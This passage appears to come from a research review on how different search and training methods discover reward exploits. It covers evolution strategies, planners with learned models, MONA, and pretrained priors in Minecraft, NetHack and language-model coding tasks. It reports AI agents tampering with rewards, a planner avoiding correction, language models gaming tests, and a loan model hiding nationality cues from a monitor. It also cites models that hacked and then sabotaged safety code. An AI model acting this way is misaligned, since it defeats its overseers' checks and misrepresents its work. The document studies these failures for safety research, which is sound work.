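Milano and Nolfi found a case in which an evolution strategy used an exploit and reinforcement learning did not. They compared OpenAI's evolution strategy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, on simulated walking robots. The benchmark's usual reward combines progress with a bonus for staying upright, intended as a step towards walking. They trained ten robots per method with this reward and ten with progress alone. The results below are for a one-legged and a two-legged robot.

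| Reward | Evolution strategy | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | Learned to walk | Fell over after a few steps |
| Progress and a bonus for staying upright | Stood still | Learned to walk |

The bonus that PPO needed led the evolution strategy to an exploit, standing still. Milano and Nolfi think the difference probably comes from how the methods explore. PPO adds strong random variation to a robot's movements early in training, which makes walking so hard to learn that the bonus helps. This variation presumably also makes it hard to stand still. The evolution strategy's robots move with little or no randomness, and a robot that stands still will probably keep doing so after small changes to its weights. If so, standing still is a broad exploit, which averaging doesn't discourage.

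The result does not show a general difference between evolution and reinforcement learning. On a third walking task, every method learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it. On the first two robots, SAC, another reinforcement learning method, did about equally well on average with and without the bonus.

The evolution strategy also tended to find steady behaviour in Atari games. In Breakout and Centipede, it moved the player to one position and mostly kept it there. It scored about 26,000 points in Centipede, compared with about 4,200 for PPO, but only 30 in Breakout, compared with 350 for PPO. Staying in one place is not an exploit in these games, but PPO was very unlikely to find the strategy because its random actions kept moving the player. Over 21 games, PPO did significantly better in eight and the evolution strategy in six, so neither was clearly the stronger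 search, but they tended to find different solutions.

Milano and Nolfi conclude that a reward designed for one algorithm can work poorly with another. So a reward that has been tested with one type of search may still be unsafe to use with another.

### Keeping different behaviours in the population

A population can hold many solutions at once, so an evolutionary search could in principle keep intended ones alongside exploits. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, tested this with agents that could tamper with their reward. He compared NEAT, an algorithm that selects networks mainly by score, with three algorithms that look for a variety of behaviours. Novelty search ignores the score. NSLC and MAP-Elites compare scores mainly among candidates that behave alike, so a low-scoring candidate can survive if it does something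 unusual. Each algorithm had ten runs of a million evaluations. A safety score hidden from the algorithms measured the intended objective.

In the first task, an agent in a small grid earns a point per step while a diamond is in the goal area and loses a point for each rock there. Two switches reverse the value of diamonds and rocks. An agent that doesn't use the switches can earn at most 93 points, but one that reverses the value of rocks and then pushes everything into the goal area can earn 300.

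With NEAT, the average safety score fell to about −50, and even the best agents eventually scored 0. NSLC and MAP-Elites kept an honest 93-point agent in all ten runs, although a growing share of their populations tampered. Both methods grouped agents by where the diamond and rocks ended up, so an honest agent competed mainly with agents that had left the objects in similar places. Those agents gained little by tampering.

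In the second task, an agent waters tomato plants, but stepping on a certain square makes every plant appear watered. An agent that stays on this square can earn up to 54 points, compared with about 15 for agents trained to water the plants properly. Every algorithm that used the score found the best tampering strategy within its first 100 evaluations. The three diversity-seeking algorithms also kept some agents that watered the plants instead of tampering, but did not reliably find ones that watered very well.

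This second result depends heavily on how Nilsen measured behaviour. He counted how many plants an agent watered and how many different squares it visited. The first count comes close to measuring the intended objective, and designers who can measure that objective could include it in the score. Nilsen acknowledges that the measure may be unrealistically specific to the task.

He therefore repeated the experiments with general measures based only on the agents' actions. In the tomato task, every agent in the final NSLC populations tampered in all ten runs, and the agents differed only in their routes to the same square. In the diamond task, NSLC and MAP-Elites still kept honest agents in many runs, probably because tampering took more skill there than doing the task properly. Novelty search, which had done well with the specific measure, failed in both tasks.

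Even when honest agents survive in the population, the tampering agents have higher measured scores, so choosing the best-scoring agent means choosing one that tampers. Picking an honest agent requires a held-out check, such as Nilsen's safety score.

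## Planning with a model

A planner uses a model of its environment to compare the predicted outcomes of possible actions before it acts. It can therefore use its model to find an exploit and carry it out on the first real attempt, whereas evolution and reinforcement learning can favour an exploit only after it has been tried at least once.

A planner can find a real exploit that takes several unrewarded steps, because it counts the reward at the end. It can also pick a plan that looks good only because the model or the scoring rule is wrong. A more accurate model makes real exploits easier to find but removes those that exist only in the model.

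### Exploits several steps away

An exploit that takes ten specific actions is nearly out of reach for random exploration. With four choices at each step, a planner with an accurate model can check all of the roughly one million possible sequences without acting at all. It usually needs far fewer calculations, because many sequences pass through the same states. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts at the end of the attempt and works backwards. For each state *s* at time *t*, it computes the most reward still available:

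*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the state the action leads to. With 1,000 states, four actions and ten steps, this takes 40,000 evaluations.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small grid world whose exploit requires this kind of foresight. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it sees a box fall in, so the agent is meant to push in only one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first box too.

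Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself and takes extra steps, but the reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an attempt lasts at most 50. A planner that looks far enough ahead therefore chooses the exploit whenever there is time to complete it. If its horizon ends before the second box falls in, it predicts no benefit from blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues ran value iteration with different horizons. Planners with very short horizons and no other guidance failed to push in even one box. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made blocking the camera more common. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the planner could look further ahead without using this exploit. So a horizon can be long enough for the task but too short for the exploit only if the exploit takes longer than the task.

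### How selection favours errors

A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one whose value its model overestimates. If all the plans are equally good, for example, the planner picks the one whose value the model overestimates most.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The overestimate does no harm in this example because every plan is equally good. It becomes harmful when the model is least accurate about bad plans. The best-looking bad plan can then be rated above the best-looking good one if the planner compares enough plans, as can happen with wrong answers in best-of-N sampling.

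Real planners differ from this calculation in two ways. Similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 near-copies of a plan are less likely to include a large error than 1,000 unrelated plans. But many planners also refine their best candidates over several rounds, which can lead them step by step to an error that random sampling would almost never find.

### A Doom agent trained inside a model

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 attempts.

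The training data were recordings of 10,000 attempts at the game by an agent that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame of the recordings, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. An evolution strategy then searched for a small controller that survived as long as possible in this predicted game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the model's monsters from firing for a whole attempt. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller received the prediction network's internal state as an input. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which makes it easier to find ways to manipulate the game.

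To address this, they made the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the model's predictions vary, and they trained controllers at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

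A random agent scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. They may have earned those scores without finding an exploit. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, the monsters in the model never fire at a temperature of 0.1, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would survive, so training had little to select for. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence that the search itself found a flaw.

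At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. The randomness presumably made the exploits unreliable. At 1.30, the average score fell because the model had become too difficult to learn from, although the results varied less.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm. It computed each action directly from its inputs, without comparing possible futures. A planner or a reinforcement learner could have found the same flaw in the same model, so the case is better evidence about the effect of the model they searched than about the effect of their search method.

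### When longer planning makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested what happens when a planner searches a learned model for longer. They mainly used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 sequences of actions and predicts how close each one will get to a goal. It keeps the 30 best, samples 300 new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to check the predictions against results that the search had not used.

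In one task, the agent had to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The share of 148 problems solved rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds of planning, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. On average, about 85 percent of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44 percent was real after 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly for errors in the model.

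The errors arose because the positions recorded in the training data changed by only half as much as the positions visible in the images. The model therefore underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans solved 82 percent of the problems.

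Limiting the size of the actions raised success on this task from 39 to 52 percent. It didn't help in a task with a robot arm, where the failed plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The model's predictions were also of little use for detecting failures, because they made failed plans look about as good as successful ones.

Longer planning is not always harmful. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 percent, and in two it was zero. Tripling the number of candidates per round in the two-room task also did no harm. Success was 45 percent, compared with 39 percent, which is not a significant difference. Adding rounds seems to have done more harm than adding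 candidates, perhaps because each round moves the search further towards the model's errors.

Replanning can hide the problem. The usual procedure for the two-room task stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. With two such plans, the agent solved 88 percent of the problems. Readers of a benchmark that reports only this figure can't tell what a longer search would do.

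### Exact search and the empty translation

Weak and strong search can be compared cleanly in machine translation. A translation program searches over sequences of words and scores each sequence by the probability a neural network gives it. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) changed only the search, using the same network and the same 2,169 English sentences throughout.

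Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations, here ten, and extends them all. Stahlberg and Byrne also wrote an exact search, which always finds the translation the model rates most probable. This is possible because every added word lowers a translation's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one.

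| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The highest-scoring translation contained no words for more than half of the sentences. If a network gives each word of a good 20-word translation an average probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would score higher. This happens more often with longer sentences, and the highest-scoring translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 words or word fragments.

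Beam search misses this exploit because it discards the empty translation early, when ten other beginnings look more probable. Only the weakness of the search kept the exploit out of the results. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also argues that imperfect search can hide large flaws in translation models.

The model also scored translations too highly when they were too short but not empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the original, many of the results were still far too short. Dividing the score by the length corrected this, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search, with a BLEU score of 36.4 compared with 37.0 on a smaller set of sentences. When they instead set the length to that of the human translation, exact search could no longer improve its score by shortening the translation, and it did better than beam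 search had, with a BLEU score of 37.9.

A better network also helped. The best one tested gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8 percent of sentences, about half as often as the network in the main experiment.

### Keeping the planner where the model is reliable

One common defence trains an ensemble, meaning several models of the same environment. The models usually agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. A planner can average their predictions and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

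score = average predicted reward − λ × disagreement

Averaging alone reduces the overestimate. If five models have independent errors of the same size, averaging them cuts the overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans from 3.2σ to 1.4σ. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate falls only to 2.5σ, and even averaging an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 2.3σ.

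In the two-room task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five models. The success rate rose from 39 to 61 percent, while the model with corrected data reached 82 percent. The shared error in the training data may explain the remaining gap, since penalising disagreement doesn't help when all five models make the same error.

The researchers' own method did better. A small network uses two successive predicted states to estimate the total movement that the actions between them should have produced. The planner then penalises a plan whose actions add up to a different total. This raised success to 76 percent in the two-room task and from 64 to 79 percent in the robot arm task, and added at most 3.1 percent to the planning time. Planners that had no serious problem to begin with did not improve significantly, and success for one of them dropped from 67 to 52 percent. Designers would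 therefore need to test a planner before deciding whether to add the check.

Another defence is to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from situations the agent has actually encountered, so that small prediction errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can safely look. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. If the set of policies is rich enough, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in trivial cases or when the model happens to put all the policies in the correct order.

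The paper therefore allows small reversals and rules out only those in which the model and reality each favour a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state in any situation, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The longest safe horizon is then

*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. The model has to be 100 times as accurate for the planner to look about ten times as far ahead. The formula covers the worst case, so many planners could look further without harm. It also covers only errors in the model, so an exploit that works in reality, such as blocking the camera, may fit within the safe horizon.

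With these defences, a planner stays close to its data and so misses any improvement that lies beyond it, as *SAFER* (2026) points out for self-driving cars. The alternative is to collect data in unfamiliar situations, but a car can crash while doing so. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on the action sequences the planner proposes, so that the model learns to predict the unusual situations that planning leads to.

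A designer can also restrict what the planner proposes. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the learned model mainly to judge proposed plans and make short corrections to them, which improved control without changing the model. A search over fewer and more ordinary candidates is less likely to hit a large error in the model.

### Planning to change the reward

An accurate model can introduce a different risk if it also predicts how the agent's actions would affect the program that computes its reward. The planner may then find that changing this program is the easiest way to get a high score. Whether it selects that plan depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate future outcomes.

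Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two kinds of planner. Let *S*ₜ be the state at time *t* and Θₜ the reward function in force at that time. A standard planner that makes its choice at time *k* maximises

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

which is the reward it will actually receive. The alternative is to judge every future state by the reward function in force now:

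Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ).

Their example is a grid with rocks and diamonds, much like the one Nilsen used to test evolutionary algorithms. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can walk onto two switches that reverse these values, or visit the user, who corrects the mistake.

Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. Without tampering or correction, the agent can earn 2 points per step by moving only the rocks into the goal area. If it makes diamonds worth 1 point too and moves in all three objects, it receives 3 points per step, so a standard planner tampers. A planner that judges outcomes by the present reward function values the same outcome at only 2 − 1 = 1 point per step, so it has no incentive to tamper.

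But a planner that uses its present reward function may also resist correction. If it accounts for how a new reward function would change its later actions, it has an incentive to protect the present one. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if it would keep pursuing the present reward function whatever happens. This planner has no incentive to avoid or cause a change, so it lets the user correct the mistake and then collects the diamond.

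The argument holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's choices. If people can read the function, for instance, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The agent must also evaluate predicted states with its current reward function. An agent that only learns to predict the rewards it receives would also count rewards from tampering.

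Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function doesn't correct flaws in how an agent is scored. The CoastRunners boat would still circle, because its current reward function rewards hitting targets. The box-pushing agent would still block the camera, because that changes the camera's view without changing the reward function.

### MONA

Reinforcement learning can produce multi-step exploits without an explicit model, because it credits early actions with rewards that come later. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this. Training reinforces each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future:

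reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer must judge the step without seeing how it turns out, so a step that sets up a later exploit gets no extra reward unless the overseer already thinks the step is a good idea.

Besides the camera task, the MONA paper includes two tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, took two steps. In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was clearly hacking by about step 500 of training. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list.

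Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured score than MONA over ten runs of each method, but MONA did better on held-out tests. Both models tried the multi-step exploit during training, so MONA didn't prevent the model from finding it, but it did prevent training from amplifying it.

In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. The designers made the correct answers match nationality every time but the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. Right answers earned 1 point and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

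Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit in five runs, while MONA stayed at about 0.4. The hacking model described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and used the tone of the text to make its decision. Another language model checked the rewritten texts for references to nationality and almost never flagged any. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the hacking model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

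The approval has to be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its text, and the hacking returned.

MONA also removed an exploit that an agent was already using. In the camera task, one agent always hacked at the start of training. It learned to push in a single box instead, in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. MONA must therefore do more than steer exploration away from the exploit.

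MONA's main drawback is that training can't discover good strategies whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because experts at first took it for a mistake. With perfect approval, MONA would still find the best strategy, and approval based on an expert's expected results would make it at least as good as that expert. In the camera task, however, noisy approval meant the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and a longer horizon brings back the risk of hacking.

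MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

The results come from small tasks that the researchers designed to contain multi-step exploits. They also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored. Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding hints in their bids, but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up.

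## Exploration guided by a pretrained model

A pretrained model can guide a search by giving it a prior, which makes some behaviours much more likely than others from the start. The model doesn't have to predict the outcome of each action to do this. Unlike undirected exploration, a model that has learned from people's play or writing favours sensible sequences of actions.

A better prior can make both exploits and intended solutions easier to reach, so which one the search finds first depends on which is more likely under the prior. Suppose random actions would practically never produce either. If a prior raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000 for the exploit and 1 in a million for the intended solution, the search finds the exploit first about 99 percent of the time. If another prior gives the exploit the same chance but raises the intended solution's chance to 1 in 100, the search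 finds the intended solution first about 99 percent of the time.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents at OpenAI to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. An agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to collect one log. If it had a 50 percent chance of attacking at each step, it would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. With a 99 percent chance of continuing to attack at each step, it would succeed 55 percent of the time.

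To give an agent such habits, the researchers recorded paid players for about 2,000 hours and trained a network to infer the players' actions from the video. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with actions, and a second model learned to imitate the players in them. The researchers also made an early-game model by training this broad model further on videos of people starting a new world.

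Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that more often than not takes proficient players over 20 minutes. The agents earned rewards for items along the way, such as 1 point for a crafting table and 4 for an iron pickaxe. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for random behaviour to keep the agent trying different actions. They replaced this bonus with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so an agent with no reason to prefer one action would act as a person might.

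| Starting point | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never reliably collected logs |
| Broad model | About 13 | Reached iron ore and furnaces but couldn't smelt iron |
| Early-game model | About 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

The agent that started from the early-game model made iron pickaxes in over 80 percent of attempts, compared with 57 percent for human players with the same goal. Without the KL penalty, it learned to obtain only the first four items. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it could earn rewards with them.

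This penalty protects skills better than it blocks exploits. It averages over the actions the pretrained model would take, so it mainly penalizes an agent for dropping them. Raising an exploit's share from 0.1 to 50 percent adds about 0.7 nats to this penalty. It would add about 2.8 nats to the usual version, which averages over the new behaviour. The researchers also weakened the penalty after every update, and over the roughly 4,000 updates it fell to about an eighth of its initial strength.

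### Crafting without crafting

Dharna and colleagues report that the agent trained from the broad model found an exploit in Minecraft's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it or used any materials. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way and then had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe.

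The agent trained from the early-game model didn't do this. Dharna and colleagues hypothesize that this model had a stronger prior for gathering resources and making basic tools. An agent that can use a real crafting table can get further items with it, but not with a phantom one.

The rewards make this plausible. The four items that come after the crafting table (wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace) are worth 4 points in total. Suppose an agent succeeds at phantom crafting 90 percent of the time and at making a real table 60 percent of the time. Phantom crafting is then worth 0.9 points on average, and real crafting is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4*q*), where *q* is the share of the later points that the agent goes on to collect. Real crafting scores higher only if *q* is above 12.5 percent, so an agent that is bad at the later steps has little incentive to give up the exploit.

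The early-game model did start with more of the relevant skills. In tests of larger versions of both models before reinforcement learning, the broad model made a crafting table about once every five hours of play, and the early-game model made one about once every two hours.

It is less clear how much damage the exploit did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers blamed it for the broad model's failure to learn even the prerequisites for making a pickaxe. But the original paper reports that training from the broad model got as far as mining iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. It suggests that this agent stopped there because the broad model was initially too unlikely to smelt iron. The two accounts may describe different runs, or the agent may have made its tools properly but got its furnaces by phantom crafting. Phantom crafting would also explain why it couldn't smelt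 anything, though neither paper says so.

Baker and colleagues ran each main training experiment only once, and neither paper reports how often phantom crafting occurred. The contrast shows that a broad prior doesn't prevent an exploit, but it is weaker evidence that the early-game prior would reliably prevent this one.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

In Minecraft, the pretrained model supplied the actions. A language model can instead supply rewards for an agent that learns to act by itself. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to guide agents in NetHack. They gave it pairs of short game messages, such as "The door opens." and "It's solid stone.", and had it choose which suggested more progress. A small network learned to predict these preferences and turned them into a reward for each message. Unlike a novelty bonus, which rewards anything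 unfamiliar, this reward favours events that a knowledgeable player would expect to lead to progress.

To stop an agent from repeating one rewarding event, the researchers divided the reward by *N*³, where *N* is the number of times the message had appeared in the current attempt. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first, and the total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first, however often the message appears. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons although it had no action for doing so.

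In the Oracle task, an agent earns a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Agents with only the task reward made no meaningful progress, and adding RND or either of two other novelty methods didn't help. Rewarding every message equally, without the language model's preferences, didn't help either. An agent with both the task reward and the language model's reward succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts. Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent for the same result.

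The successful agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold, ate it and then looked for another monster, which it avoided attacking. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the nearby monster might eventually look like the Oracle. When it did, the environment recorded a success because it checked only which character appeared to be next to the agent.

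Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the exploit emerged only when they combined the two rewards. They say the language model's reward gave the agent new capabilities, which it could then use to exploit the task reward. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the language model's reward had created a more powerful search that reached rarer parts of the game.

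Some of the evidence fits that conjecture. An agent trained only on the language model's reward killed more monsters and lived longer than one trained on the game score, and the exploit requires both fighting and long survival. The reward may also have encouraged the exploit more directly, since the messages the language model rated highest include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat.

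But the power of the search can't fully explain the exploit. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without much changing their meaning, its preferences changed, and the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The original version also solved the intended task, though less often, when the researchers counted only successes without hallucination. The exploit was therefore probably the easier of two solutions the agent could learn.

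The same prior also made agents less likely to kill their pets in NetHack. Players start with a pet, and killing it can raise the score, partly because the pet otherwise kills monsters that the player could have killed. An agent trained on the score killed its pet 99 percent of the time, while one trained only on the language model's reward did so 33 percent of the time and still got a higher score.

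Klissarov and colleagues changed the environment so that agents could eat the items they carried, which had mostly been impossible before. This may not have affected the exploit, since a player can also eat a corpse from the floor, but it makes the failure of earlier studies to find the exploit less reliable evidence than the comparisons within the paper.

### Cheating in the worked examples

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model generates its own exploration, so its dispositions and knowledge can affect what training discovers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer report, describes agents that had to repair bugs in software projects. Some downloaded a later version of the project, which already contained the fix, and inspected its code. A random search would almost never produce the necessary commands, but a model that knows how programmers install software can produce them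 right away.

The Countdown-Code experiments show that a small amount of earlier exposure can change what a model tries. Khalifa and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the worked examples for fine-tuning. It occasionally cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't solve a problem. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the tests, so they also kept the 1.2 percent that cheated, about 190 examples.

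The cheating examples appear to have caused the hacking. In a control experiment, the researchers removed them and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. The final model solved about 78 percent of problems honestly, the best result of any version they tried. The model trained with the examples cheated in 96 percent of its answers in the final evaluation.

Such a small share is enough because reinforcement learning makes many attempts. With 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, a model that cheated as often as its examples would cheat about three times per step.

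In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters each on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Hacking rose most slowly with 5 percent. Llama 3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80 percent of the time with all three shares. With 5 percent cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 40 percent, but with the higher shares both levelled off at 45 to 52 percent.

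The proportion of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20 percent after fine-tuning on the original set, which had about 190 cheating examples, but reached 80 percent after fine-tuning on the smaller set, which had only 100. However, the smaller set also had far fewer honest examples, so the model may have been worse at solving the problems properly.

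Honest examples may even have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to cheat. Without any fine-tuning, the model learned to cheat and did so in about 60 percent of its answers after reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on a set of examples in which 5 percent showed cheating, the rate was 19 percent. The other 95 percent showed the model how to solve the problems, which presumably made the intended solution easier to reach. The two rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

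Exposure to one exploit can also make others more likely. Khalifa and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, before and after training on Countdown-Code. They showed the models some of the tests and used another language model to check the solutions that passed those tests for cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of cheating solutions rose from 3 to 38 percent. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3 percent after fine-tuning and rose to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. The models had evidently learned something more general than one exploit, because on these problems they mostly wrote the expected outputs into their programs instead of rewriting the tests.

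### Telling the model about the exploits

Some experiments give the model hints about exploits instead of relying on it to find them by chance. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model trains on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program fails. The prompt hints at two exploits: ending the program before the tests run, and returning the expected outputs directly. The paper takes the idea of giving hints from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude models in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings.

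Hints make it practical to study what happens after a model learns to hack. But they raise the chance of discovery by an unknown amount, so experiments that use them can't show how often the model would have found the exploits unaided. *Shallow Beliefs* also fine-tunes a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, but they failed. This experiment doesn't test discovery either, because it concerns what happens after a model learns to hack.

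Developers can try to shift the prior in the other direction. The *MiMo-V2.6* developers added alignment data to an intermediate stage of training after early versions of the model tended to hack. They also cleaned up the environments, had a separate agent search them for weaknesses, and monitored training, so the effect of the data alone is unclear. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers a similar hypothesis for why its regularisation method suppressed the run_tests() exploit. The method may have left reinforcement learning with fewer hacks to sample and reinforce.

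Worked examples can also influence a search through its score. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used Countdown-Code with a set of examples, 10 percent of which cheated. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the test results alone quickly learned to cheat. The paper's method added a learned reward for answers that resembled the examples. A model trained this way cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true score. Most of the examples were honest, so a model that always cheated would have been easy to tell apart from them. The paper warns that the method won't always prevent hacking.

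### Does cautious training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model closer to its prior made exploits worse, the opposite of what we would expect if a good prior protects against them. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation. The versions used β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher β holds the model more strongly to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using three small reward models to supply the score and the share of correct answers as the held-out check.

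Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased. They argue that conservative training narrows the range of a model's answers, which leaves the model fewer legitimate ways to improve in later training and pushes it towards exploiting flaws in the reward models.

The experiment is too weak to support this conclusion. It tests only three settings, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The paper gives a p-value below 0.05 for the trend, but three results can fall in only six orders, so a perfect upward trend would occur by chance one time in six. The second stage also penalized moving away from the starting model, and the strength of that penalty depended on β too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the earlier training from that of the later penalty.

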